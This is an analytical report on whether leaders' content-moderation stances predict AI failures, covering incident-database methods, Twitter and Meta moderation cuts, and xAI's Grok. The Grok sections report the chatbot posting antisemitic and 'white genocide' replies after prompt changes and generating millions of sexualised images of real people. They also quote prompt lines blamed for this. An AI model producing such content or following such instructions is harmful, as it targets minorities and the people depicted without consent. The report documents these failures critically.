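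*Do Leadership Stances on Content Moderation Predict AI Deployment Failures?* acknowledges that it has only three yearly data points and that the construct validity of its incident index (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure) is weak. The index adds bans on abusive accounts to lawsuits, although a ban may mean that a company prevented harm and a lawsuit is an allegation of harm. The volume of text in the usage index is inflated because newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and because Google puts AI into every search.

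In the three-factor equation, incidents divided by exposure equals $p \times r$. This ratio would fall by 80 percent if AI became five times safer (a lower $p$) or if people became five times less likely to report its failures (a lower $r$). Trout and colleagues believe that underreporting is growing as AI becomes routine, and that this outweighs the extra reports that come from greater public attention. They also note that the companies' figures include harm the companies prevented, which biases the count in the other direction. Usage seems to be growing faster than recorded incidents, but how much less harm AI now causes per use is much less certain.

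The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 while daily ChatGPT messages grew by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12 percent. One possible reason is that a company finds more violations when it spends more on looking for them.

The same effect could badly mislead anyone who studies moderation cuts using companies' own figures. A developer that lays off the people who look for abuse will probably find less of it, publish lower numbers and appear safer. Counts based on press reports may err in the opposite direction if the layoffs make reporters suspicious. A researcher could therefore get opposite answers from the two kinds of data even if the harm rate hadn't changed.

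### Whose incident is it?

Testing the hypothesis requires linking every incident to a company. The AIID has separate fields for the developer, which built or supplied the system, and the deployer, which put it into use. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the two were the same in almost 45 percent of the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025. When they differ, the analyst has to decide which one to blame. If a shop gives another company's chatbot careless instructions and it fails on the shop's website, the developer's attitude to moderation may have had little to do with the failure.

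In 9.4 percent of incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80 percent of those involved deepfakes, many of them shared anonymously on social media. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because fake sexual images are the failures that a leader's moderation stance ought to predict best and also the ones most likely to be missing from a count by company.

AIID editors may also list an attacker or a scammer as a deployer. When hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, for example, the database named both the hackers and Meta as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues avoided this by applying the definitions in the EU's AI Act, under which a person who uses AI privately isn't a deployer. They had two AI models assign the roles independently and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over three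 runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for the company that provided the system but only 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer, so some of these decisions are close even with fixed definitions.

Company totals can change without any new failure. Atherton and McGregor warn that the totals reflect current tagging practice and may change after editors clean up old records. Totals by leader would be more misleading. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes in just one of their categories. A careless count would attribute all of these to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and opposes moderation, although a company's rules on hate speech don't affect how well its cars detect obstacles.

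Incident dates matter because the hypothesis is about what happens after a signal appears. AIID editors prefer the date of the harmful event, then the date when harm first occurred. If they can't establish either, they may use the date of a lawsuit or a news report. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings and could date 1,036 of them by the start of the harm. For the other 865, they had to use the date in the database. Their results held up under either dating rule, but a study of staff cuts might be more sensitive. If a chatbot harmed someone in March, the company cut its safety team in June and the victim sued in September, a record dated by the lawsuit would make the cut appear to come before the harm.

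One record can also represent almost any amount of harm. The AIID's guide tells editors not to create a separate record for every image or post in a campaign, so Grok's estimated 3 million sexualised images could count as one incident, as could a single court filing with invented citations. For the self-harm case study, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID and found 12 matching cases for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of those harms came from two records, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about a survey of harmful chatbot characters. By contrast, their search of the OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

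The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the severity of harm from each AIID incident in ten categories, so an analyst can give a death more weight than an embarrassing answer. The scores don't correct for incidents missing from the database.

Those missing incidents are unlikely to be a random sample. Richards and colleagues describe the AIID's sources as almost exclusively English-language media reports, chosen by a few prolific submitters. One submitter told them that the search for further reports on an incident ended when the articles added nothing new or time ran out. A developer whose customers mostly speak Arabic or Chinese will probably have few records there, however often its products fail. The OECD monitor reduces this bias by reading several languages, but it still misses events that no journalist wrote about. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents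 that Allmendinger and colleagues studied.

Mengesha and colleagues cite an American chatbot that produces something shocking and goes viral as one example of what gets into the databases most easily. Grok fits that description rather well. Its replies on X are public, so anyone can screenshot a bad one. When ChatGPT gives a similar answer in a private conversation, other people usually find out only if the user shares it.

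## What followed the moderation cuts at Twitter and Meta

Most posts on social networks are public, so researchers can sample them directly, without relying on journalists to report bad ones, to check what happened at two companies whose leaders said they wanted less moderation. Twitter cut its safety staff after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its rules and scaled back its automated enforcement in January 2025. The harm in both cases came from users' posts, not from Grok or Meta's chatbots, so these cases are evidence about AI developers only by analogy.

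### Which staff left Twitter

The staffing figures that Australia's online safety regulator obtained from X Corp., Twitter's new parent company, show that the cuts were uneven. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) breaks them down by type of work:

| Staff worldwide | October 27, 2022 | May 31, 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, with contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
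| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by the company | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Contractors did most of the reviewing, and most of them stayed. The total number of moderators, employed and contract, fell 13 percent, from 2,720 to 2,356. If X Corp. counted all of them as trust and safety staff, the rest of that workforce, which supported the moderators and included engineers, fell 63 percent, from 1,342 to 493. A measure that counted only moderators would have shown a small cut.

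After the purchase, Twitter's median response time to user reports of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for tweets and from 16 hours to 28 for direct messages. The delay matters more for direct messages because Twitter had no automated tools to detect hate there and relied entirely on users' reports.

Twitter's decisions on those reports changed less than the speed of its responses. Users made about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct in the nine months before the purchase, and Twitter agreed with 0.86 percent of them. In the seven months afterwards, it agreed with 0.75 percent of about 830,000 reports. Reports per day rose by nearly a quarter, but the eSafety Commissioner saw no significant difference in how Twitter treated them. All these figures come from X Corp. eSafety found that several of the company's answers were incorrect or significantly incomplete at the deadline, although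 X Corp. later supplied more information.

Besides cutting staff, Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022. It also let banned users return. X Corp. told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, about 6,103 reinstated accounts, which eSafety took to be the Australian ones, and said it gave none of them extra scrutiny. Twitter had suspended 194 of them for hateful conduct. Press reports put the worldwide number of reinstated accounts at 62,000. Any rise in hate after October 2022 could be due to the returning users, the staff cuts, or something outside the company.

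### How much hate speech rose

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, tracked English-language hate speech on the platform from January 2022 to June 9, 2023, a period that includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. At five randomly chosen five-minute intervals each day, they collected posts containing at least one word from a list of hateful terms. A word list also picks up harmless posts, such as those by people objecting to a slur or using it about themselves. To remove these, the researchers ran every post through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1, and dropped those scoring below 0.7 for toxicity or above 0.3 for sexual explicitness. When they checked the filter by hand, 44 of 100 random posts from before filtering were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 from after it.

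More hateful posts could simply mean more posts. For comparison, Hickey and colleagues also collected posts containing the common words "thing", "any" or "tell". The weekly averages, scaled up from the sampled minutes, were:

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Comparison posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
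| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on comparison posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |

The increase in hateful posts is fairly robust. It was 44 percent without the worst week, and it stayed near 50 percent with a different Perspective score or with reposts excluded. Posts with transphobic slurs rose the most, by 260 percent, compared with 42 percent for racist slurs and about 30 percent for homophobic ones. But the sample covers only five five-minute intervals a day, less than 2 percent of the week, so the averages are based on roughly 40 actual posts a week before the purchase and 55 after it.

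The comparison of likes is less reliable. Hickey and colleagues put the rise in likes on ordinary posts at 4 percent in their introduction and 24 percent in their results, but the weekly averages they report imply 32 percent. For hateful posts, they describe likes as doubling in the abstract but report a 70 percent rise in the results. Likes on hateful posts rose faster by any of these figures, but the gap is much smaller if likes on ordinary posts rose 32 percent rather than 4 percent.

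Other counts showed larger increases. An earlier analysis of the first weeks after the purchase, using a longer word list, found that hate speech had about doubled. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which eSafety cites, found that antisemitic tweets in English rose by 106 percent between June 2022 and February 2023. All the counts show an increase, but its size depends on which words and weeks the researchers chose.

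### A rise that began too early

Hate speech on Twitter started to rise just before Musk took over, so the staff cuts that followed can't have started the increase. Hickey and colleagues say they can't attribute the increase to any policy at the company because they don't know enough about what changed inside it and when.

They suggest that users may have expected looser moderation because Musk had promised it, and may have begun to behave accordingly. If so, a leader's stance can cause harm before employees change how they work. A permissive reputation might attract similar users to a chatbot, but they would still have to get the model to produce what they wanted.

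Hateful posts may have risen for other reasons. The US held midterm elections shortly after the purchase, and Hickey and colleagues think many hateful posts were probably about them. The biggest spike, in April 2023, came during a boycott of the beer brand Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman. Twitter also deleted its specific protections for transgender people that month, so an outside event and a policy change overlapped even in the category that rose most. Measuring the same slurs on another network over the same weeks would have helped separate their effects, but the study covered only Twitter.

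The later changes at the company could still have kept hate speech high. It stayed high until at least May 2023, long after the elections, and anticipation alone seems a weak explanation for that. But its persistence doesn't show which of the changes mattered.

### Did fewer people see it?

On December 2, 2022, Musk wrote that views of hate speech "continue to decline, despite significant user growth". The company's policy was "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning it would leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people. If that worked, a rise in the number of hateful posts might do little harm.

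X Corp. told eSafety that posts it had labelled as hateful got 81 percent less reach than a "healthy" post, and it had earlier published a claim that toxic tweets got a third as many views as others. It gave the regulator the 300 terms behind the second figure, and eSafety confirmed that they were broadly associated with hateful conduct. Both figures could be right without supporting Musk's claim of a decline, because they compare hateful posts with other posts, not with hateful posts in the past. They also don't account for the number of hateful posts, which affects total views.

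Hickey and colleagues used likes as a stand-in for views because they had no view counts from before the purchase. In data from 2023, posts with more likes tended to have more views, with a rank correlation of 0.61 (1 would be a perfect match). The average hateful post got 2.4 likes before the purchase and 2.7 after it. That 13 percent rise, combined with a 49 percent rise in the number of hateful posts, accounts for most of the 70 percent rise in their total likes.

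This is good evidence against the idea that reach fell enough to offset the extra posts. It doesn't directly test Musk's claim, because he was describing the first five weeks and the averages cover more than seven months. Likes could also have risen without a rise in views if the people who saw these posts had become more sympathetic to them. Still, X Corp. had the view counts and could have published them for the months before and after the purchase.

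### Bots and advertisements

Musk wanted some moderation to be stricter. In April 2022 he promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". His stance therefore predicted stricter enforcement against fake accounts, although the loss of engineers would be expected to weaken it.

Hickey and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that posted the same hashtags in the same order, shared unusually similar sets of reposts, or were active at the same times. None of these groups posted significantly less after the purchase. Bot-detection scores rose between random samples of 100 accounts from before and after. When the team sampled by post instead, which gives busy accounts more weight, the increase was not statistically significant. Posts promoting cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often contain spam, had been falling but began to rise. So bots did not decrease and may have increased, which fits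 the staffing figures better than the owner's stated wishes. However, the methods are rough, and one flagged the National Basketball Association's official account as part of a coordinated network.

In *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2024) examined 34,606 ads from a random 1 percent of all tweets from July to December 2022. Twitter allows sexual content in ordinary posts but bans it in ads. About 38 percent of the ads broke the ban, and about 63 percent of those were gone two weeks later.

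The share of an average day's ads that disappeared within two weeks rose after the purchase, from about 28 percent to about 44 percent starting in mid-November. The increase may only mean that there were more bad ads to remove, so enforcement could have weakened after the staff cuts even though removals rose. If Twitter caught 70 percent of bad ads throughout, removals would rise from 28 to 44 percent of all ads when the share of bad ads rose from 40 to 63 percent. Vekaria and colleagues don't give separate catch rates for before and after the purchase, and advertisers deleted some of the ads themselves.

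From December 2022, more of the ads that Twitter had not removed contained links that security services flagged as malicious. Vekaria and colleagues suggest that the return of suspended accounts may be responsible, or that Twitter needed more than two weeks to catch this type of ad.

### What Twitter removed before

Staff cuts can weaken only the moderation that staff were already doing. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) provides a low baseline. The study sampled 540,000 tweets from all 375 million posted publicly on September 21, 2022, five weeks before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Native speakers of eight languages labelled the sample, with three people judging each tweet against Twitter's own definition of hate. Five months after they were posted, 80 percent of the hateful tweets were still online.

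Moderators may not have removed all of the 20 percent that had gone, since users also delete their own tweets and accounts. Suspensions, which are definitely the platform's decision, accounted for 8.6 percent. With other features of the tweet and its author held constant, a hateful tweet was at most about 3 percentage points more likely to disappear than a neutral one. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content, so Twitter could evidently remove content when it tried.

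Musk owned Twitter for most of the five months, which ended around February 2023. The old management had only five weeks to act on these tweets, so this isn't a clean measure of its moderation. But an earlier study cited by Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed only 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets within a month of their posting in 2020, well before Musk bought the company. Facebook's removal rate was about 5 percent in 2021, according to leaked documents.

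These numbers limit how much of the later rise the staff cuts could explain. If Twitter had gone from removing 20 percent of hateful tweets to removing none, the number left online would have risen from 80 to 100 out of every 100 posted, an increase of a quarter. Hickey and colleagues found an increase of half, which suggests that people were also posting more hate. This calculation may understate the effect of the cuts, because Twitter may have removed the crude slurs in their word list more often than hate in general, and because suspending someone also prevents that person's future posts.

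Tonneau and colleagues estimated that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, while Hickey and colleagues counted a few thousand a week in English. Their word list and strict filter catch only the most blatant posts, and other hateful posts may have followed a different trend.

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get in their first ten minutes, and people review them from the top. With the number of moderators Twitter reported for each language, this prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hate across six languages. About 1,000 moderators were enough for a large reduction in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated at the reported staffing levels. A cut of 30 percent might therefore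 do real damage in German and almost none in Arabic, where there was little moderation to lose, but a worldwide headcount would not show this difference.

### Meta's change of policy

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the company's new approach in a video on January 7, 2025. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) said it was time to "get back to our roots around free expression" and complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship. Meta replaced independent fact-checkers with notes written by users. It rewrote its hate speech rules to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. It limited automated searches to the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and relied on users to report the rest. It also began recommending political content again.

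Zuckerberg's other stated reason was that Meta was removing too many posts by mistake. Critics had been saying so for years, and the digital rights group EFF (2025) welcomed the admission. It cited a report from that week that Meta's mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ content. EFF hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules to everyone and not just to contested American political topics.

### Meta's own figures

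Meta regularly publishes two measures relevant to the results of its moderation cuts. Precision is the share of its removals that were correct. Prevalence is an estimate of how often people encounter content that breaks its rules.

Meta says it succeeded in reducing enforcement mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) showed that mistakes in the US had halved since January. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 percent on a weekly basis. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, which were more than 90 percent for Facebook and more than 87 percent for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

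A company can halve its wrongful removals by halving all removals, without getting any better at telling good posts from bad. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* cites company transparency reports showing that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after it. If 90 percent of removals were correct in both periods, Meta made about 1.8 million fewer wrongful removals and about 16 million fewer correct ones. If 80 percent were correct before the change and 90 percent after, it made 5.3 million fewer wrongful removals and 12.5 million fewer correct ones. These scenarios are illustrative because Meta published no worldwide precision figure for 2024 and some of the posts it stopped removing are now within the rules. People who put a high value on free expression could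 find either result acceptable.

On prevalence, Meta has repeatedly said that most categories stayed about the same. Each report compares one period with the one before it, and small changes can add up. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives the first step for violent and graphic content on Facebook. Meta's later reports, including Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), supply the rest:

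| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | real-world events |

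The reported level of violent material was about three times as high in mid-2026 as before the policy change. The true level may not have tripled, because the figure would also rise if reviewers began labelling more of the same material as violent. Meta also said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, which could make the latest numbers harder to compare with older ones. Other categories changed less. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Nudity on Facebook fell in 2026 after the company used large language models to close gaps in its enforcement.

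Meta's rules changed most for hate speech, and prevalence is least useful as a measure there. Meta says the prevalence of hate speech remained stable throughout 2025. But as the digital rights organisation SMEX points out, prevalence includes only content that breaks the rules. It therefore no longer includes posts that Meta decided to permit in January, however many people see them. Hate speech as defined by the old rules could have increased while the reported figure stayed stable.

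### Counts by outside groups

Advocacy groups that had opposed the change produced most of the outside evidence, and their headline numbers are much more alarming than Meta's. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns for stricter rules, published the largest study in June 2026. It used language models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 US House members, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* reported that abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

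The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. CCDH's researchers attribute this to Meta's renewed promotion of political content. Dividing by the total, as a harm rate requires, changes the picture a lot:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Change in number | Change in share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | × 3.3 | +28% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | × 4.2 | +66% |
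| Hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | × 4.3 | +71% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | × 2.5 | none |

Hate and threats became more common per comment, while bullying grew only in proportion to the number of comments. A fourfold increase in threats matters to the politicians who receive them, even if harmless comments also increased. But that increase reflects both weaker moderation and a busier comment section, and the comment section became busier because of a decision about recommendations. The classification was about 79 percent accurate, which leaves plenty of room for error in categories this rare. The later six months also coincided with the start of Donald Trump's second term, when people may have been angrier at Congress regardless of what Meta did.

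The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, analysed 337,763 comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress for *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook Directed at Jewish Members* (2025). Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30. The total number of comments rose eightfold, so the antisemitic share didn't increase and may have fallen. The data began on January 1, 2025, and the jump came on February 4, so most of the "before" period was after Zuckerberg announced the moderation cuts.

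ADL later tested Instagram's enforcement by reporting extremist and hateful content. The platform left up 93 percent of it, which ADL blamed on Meta's new policy (Jewish Insider, 2026). The test covered 150 accounts and 103 posts, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. The result is poor, but it is hard to call it a decline because in September 2024, before the policy change, ADL had found that Facebook and Instagram acted on none of the antisemitic content it reported as an ordinary user.

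UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* describes a 2025 survey by three advocacy groups of about 7,000 users, mostly women and LGBTQ people. The survey records what people in the groups most affected by the new rules said they had experienced, which Meta's figures can't show. However, it isn't a sample of all users, and there was no matching survey from before the change.

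In early 2025, CCDH also estimated that the new policy could add 277 million harmful posts a year to Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The fall in automatic removals that Ynetnews reported comes to about 36 million a year. Either the forecast was much too high or it included categories that the removal count leaves out.

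### Staffing and stance as separate signals

Musk's stance on moderation and the staff cuts at Twitter came so close together that nobody can fully separate their effects. The early rise in hate speech suggests that his stance, or at least users' expectations of it, had an effect. The failure to reduce bots suggests that the staff cuts mattered too, because Musk wanted fewer bots but had let most of the safety engineers go. Neither observation rules out the return of banned users or the elections as causes.

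Meta's January 2025 change concerned rules, software and recommendations rather than headcount, so it would not have shown up in staff numbers. Staff cuts weren't distinctive to one company either. *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024) describes layoffs of thousands of safety experts across the social media industry in 2023, with X the most aggressive in reducing protections. Headcount may become even less informative, since Meta said in December 2025 that better AI models would let it use less human review over the next few years. If the models work well, Meta could remove more harmful content with fewer reviewers.

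Public statements gave outsiders more warning at Twitter than at Meta. Musk announced his views six months before he owned the company, while Zuckerberg announced his together with the new policy. Detailed staffing figures for Twitter came out only in January 2024, more than a year after the purchase.

The evidence for the two companies also differs in quality. Independent researchers measured hate on Twitter using data that the company gave academics for free. X then withdrew that access, which reduced Hickey and colleagues' comparison sample and ended Vekaria and colleagues' data collection. Hickey and colleagues' measurements stop in June 2023, and Vekaria and colleagues' stop in December 2022. Meta's figures run to mid-2026, but the company chooses the definitions, changes how it labels samples and decides what to publish.

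Meta could find out much more than any outsider. Motyl and Ellingson, platform safety researchers, one of whom led teams at Facebook, describe experiments in which Meta researchers withheld some algorithmic protections from a share of users for at least two years. Many of those users became less active or left, while those with the strongest protections became more active over time. Because other users kept their protections during the same period, an election or a beer boycott would have affected both groups. The results they describe cover how much people used the platform, but the same design could also measure how much abuse they received.

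## xAI and the failures of Grok

Grok's record is direct evidence about an AI developer because xAI's own model produced the harmful posts, often in public replies on X, whereas users wrote the ones at Twitter and Meta. Grok had three major failures between May 2025 and January 2026. xAI attributed the first two, both in 2025, to faulty instructions that had been live for less than a day. The third, a wave of sexualised images that winter, had a much longer history.

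### "White genocide" in unrelated replies

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering ordinary questions on X with remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users pointed out the mistake, Grok apologised but then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

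xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt early that morning without authorisation. In the company's statement, which IT-Online carried, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated internal policies. xAI did not name the person. It restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

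The company had given a similar explanation in February, blaming an employee who had come from OpenAI after Grok stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI removed the instructions that had caused the change, but in April Grok still gave softened answers to the same questions. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also influencing the model in other ways, such as further training. If so, the published prompts don't reveal everything xAI does to shape Grok's answers.

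Musk had repeatedly promoted the claim about South Africa himself, which is a reason to suspect that he ordered the edit but doesn't show that he did. The episode also doesn't fit the hypothesis well. A leader who opposes moderation should want fewer restrictions on a model's output, whereas this edit forced the model to bring up one topic. An owner's habit of steering the product towards his own politics would have been a better predictor.

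### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that in June, Musk said Grok would be rewritten and asked users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Some users replied with Holocaust denial. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the line that day.

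The company itself blamed different instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its apology from that Friday, in which xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought back some old instructions. xAI ran experiments and identified three lines as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with hate speech in the same thread when it should have refused. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot. xAI then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

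The timing mostly supports this account, because the line from the weekend had been in place for a few days when the worst replies began. But the old instructions can't explain everything, because on July 5, two days before the update, Grok had already written that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Willison also could not find the blamed line in the published history, so outsiders have only xAI's word for the cause.

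Musk said on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". This agrees with xAI's finding about tone, although Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted. xAI fixed Grok's mirroring of users' tone, but according to The Decoder, the repaired prompt still instructed Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media.

The July failure is better evidence for the hypothesis than the one in May. Musk publicly asked for a less cautious model, and within weeks the model was producing hate speech. But two of the three lines xAI blamed concerned tone and engagement, and any developer that wanted a more popular chatbot might have written them. The reforms xAI promised in May didn't prevent the July failure, perhaps because they were designed to stop unauthorised edits and this failure came from an ordinary software update.

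### The sexualised images

People were asking Grok to undress women in photographs long before this became a scandal. One person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that such requests were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. In December, xAI built its editing tools into X. The Independent reported that X began offering a feature for altering real photographs on December 29. Requests to put women into bikinis or sexual poses then multiplied.

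At least three groups estimated the number of sexualised images that followed. The New York Times (2026) reviewed Grok's posts over nine days. CCDH, the nonprofit that produced the 3 million figure, used AI to help classify a random sample. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January cited an analysis covering a single day, which is summarised in *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026).

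| Estimate | Period | Sexualised images | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 9 days | at least 1.8 million, women only | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 11 days | about 3 million, all people | 273,000 |
| Analysis cited by attorneys general | 24 hours | about 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

The first two estimates start from similar totals, 4.4 million and 4.6 million images. The estimates differ mainly because the newspaper counted 41 percent of the images as sexualised, which it called a conservative estimate, while CCDH counted 65 percent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in a sample of 20,000.

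CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images that appeared to show children is less precise. It is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a generated picture adds more uncertainty. Both large estimates also rely on finished pictures, which alone don't show whether the person in them is real or consented.

These figures are unusual because they include exposure, the total number of images that Grok made. Researchers can therefore compare Grok's share of sexualised images with that of any other developer whose output is sampled in the same way.

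xAI did not give a technical cause as specific as the one it gave in July. Musk said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, and that the company would fix any such bug immediately. Hacking is a poor explanation for something that made up 41 to 65 percent of the output. Weak guardrails are a better one. Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH counted sexualised images, which is a wider category, so his statement and its estimate could both be true.

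The company restricted the feature on X to paying users on January 9. On January 14, X announced that it would stop users from creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app.

### After the January pledge

The pledge applied only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". After the announcement, Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the US could still make these images in the Grok app. In June 2026, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. The two large counts stop in January, so they can't measure how much the restrictions reduced the harm rate.

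In a class action filed in March on behalf of minors, the plaintiffs allege that xAI licensed Grok to outside apps whose customers used it to make sexual images of children. The source for this is Lieff Cabraser (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm.

Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, under state consumer protection laws. By then xAI was a subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and had changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026) reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* that Virginia alleges the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a lagging product, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Virginia says the published prompt instructed Grok to "assume good intent", stated that words like "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage, and put few restrictions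 on sexual content. It also alleges that X made misleading statements about the January changes, and that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded ways around Grok's limits. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

The company replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

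The states' allegations remain unproven, as Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026) notes. Both states drew heavily on news reports, so treating the lawsuits and the reports as separate evidence would count much of the same material twice. Anyone could check the wording of the prompt, however, because xAI published it.

### What insiders describe

The most detailed account of xAI's decisions comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who interviewed more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Musk became a constant presence at xAI's offices after leaving his government role in May 2025. He repeatedly promoted a metric in meetings called "user active seconds", the time people spent conversing with Grok.

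xAI's rules on training data changed in the same period. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's output, so that the model would not learn to make it. By the summer, one worker heard that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes, and another was regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations. The company also released AI companions with instructions to keep users talking. One of these was to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive.

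According to the same article, xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so its size may have had little to do with the pictures of women in bikinis. A small group of senior leaders handled product safety and the model's behaviour, among other things, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

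Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A larger safety team would not have helped much if managers were going to ignore its warnings.

Two former employees gave The Verge an even harsher account, relayed in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. This is the most direct evidence that his view of moderation affected Grok, but it comes from one anonymous person. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution". He and xAI did not respond to detailed questions from Siddiqui and colleagues.

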